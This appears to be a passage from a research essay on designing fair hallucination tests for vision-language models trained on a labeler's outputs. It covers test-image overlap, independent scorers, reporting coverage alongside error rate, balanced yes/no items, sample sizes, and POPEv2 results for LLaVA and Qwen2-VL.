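The test images should be new to both models and preferably come from a different source than the training images. Object HalBench and RLAIF-V's training data both draw on COCO and use similar prompts. Yu and colleagues confirmed for the RLHF-V work that no test prompt appeared in training, but a training prompt to explain the image's components in depth resembles a test prompt for a thorough description. A student could learn to describe common COCO objects accurately in this kind of answer and still make errors elsewhere.

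A scoring model should differ substantially from the labeler. SigLIP and the CLIP scorer in CLIP-DPO are separate models, but both were trained on web captions and may give higher scores to the same phrasing. Exact matching of category names, as in Zhang and colleagues' tests, would avoid this problem but would also reject correct synonyms. Human raters are the safest choice for descriptions.

The test should report coverage as well as error rate, because the two measures can rank models differently. In *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (2026), LLaVA 1.5 hallucinated in 31.3% of its AMBER descriptions and LLaVA-NeXT in 50.3%, but LLaVA 1.5 covered only 48.7% of the annotated objects, while LLaVA-NeXT covered 61.1%. Judged by hallucination rate alone, a LLaVA 1.5 student would seem to have surpassed a LLaVA-NeXT labeler before training on any labels. None of the hallucination-reduction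 methods compared in the paper had both the fewest errors and the highest coverage.

Newer models make this problem worse. *SAVAA* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL-8B hallucinates in 59.2% of its AMBER descriptions, a much higher rate than LLaVA 1.5's. Yet it covers 73.6% of the annotated objects, and only 7.7% of the objects it mentions are false, about the same share as for LLaVA 1.5. More of its descriptions contain an error mainly because it describes more. Coverage alone is no better as a measure, because a model can raise it by naming many objects and getting some wrong, as *LPOI* (2025) points out. The best solution is to compare error rates at equal coverage, as Lee did.

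Questions about location, number and relations would show whether a student's perception has improved or it only names objects more cautiously. Half the statements tested should be true and half false, so that a bias toward answering "no" doesn't raise the score. CV-Bench, a set of multiple-choice questions on counting and spatial relations, is useful for this. In *Vision-driven Preference Synthesis for Mitigating Hallucinations in VLMs*, methods that sample answers from the student left its CV-Bench score unchanged or lowered it, even though such methods can reduce hallucination. A method that built its preference pairs around visual cues raised the score.

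Most current tests are also too small. If the rates on Object HalBench were exactly 10.5% and 12.6%, the test would need about 1,800 images for the interval around the difference to exclude zero. For the larger lead on MHumanEval, about 240 responses from each model would be enough.

POPEv2 meets some of these requirements. It needs no scoring model, and the correct answer to half of its questions is "yes". But it asks only whether an object is present, and its photographs come from COCO's training set. Li, Zhou and colleagues chose them to test whether models rely on what they learned about familiar images. They also tested two preference-trained versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B. The share of hidden objects that the model correctly called absent rose from 49.0% to 53.6% with HA-DPO and to 62.8% with POVID, a method that creates rejected answers by rule. Neither result includes a labeler's score,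 and there are no results for RLAIF-V 7B or LLaVA-NeXT 34B.

Results on POPEv2 suggest that the 2B and 72B versions of Qwen2-VL would be a good pair for such a comparison. The 2B model answered 91.3% of 1,000 questions correctly and the 72B model 79.4%, a difference well beyond chance. The larger model too often answered "yes" when a black patch hid the object. The smaller model's labels might therefore correct this error, although such patches are unusual and its advantage may not extend to ordinary photographs. No one appears to have trained the larger model on the smaller one's labels and then tested both on new images.
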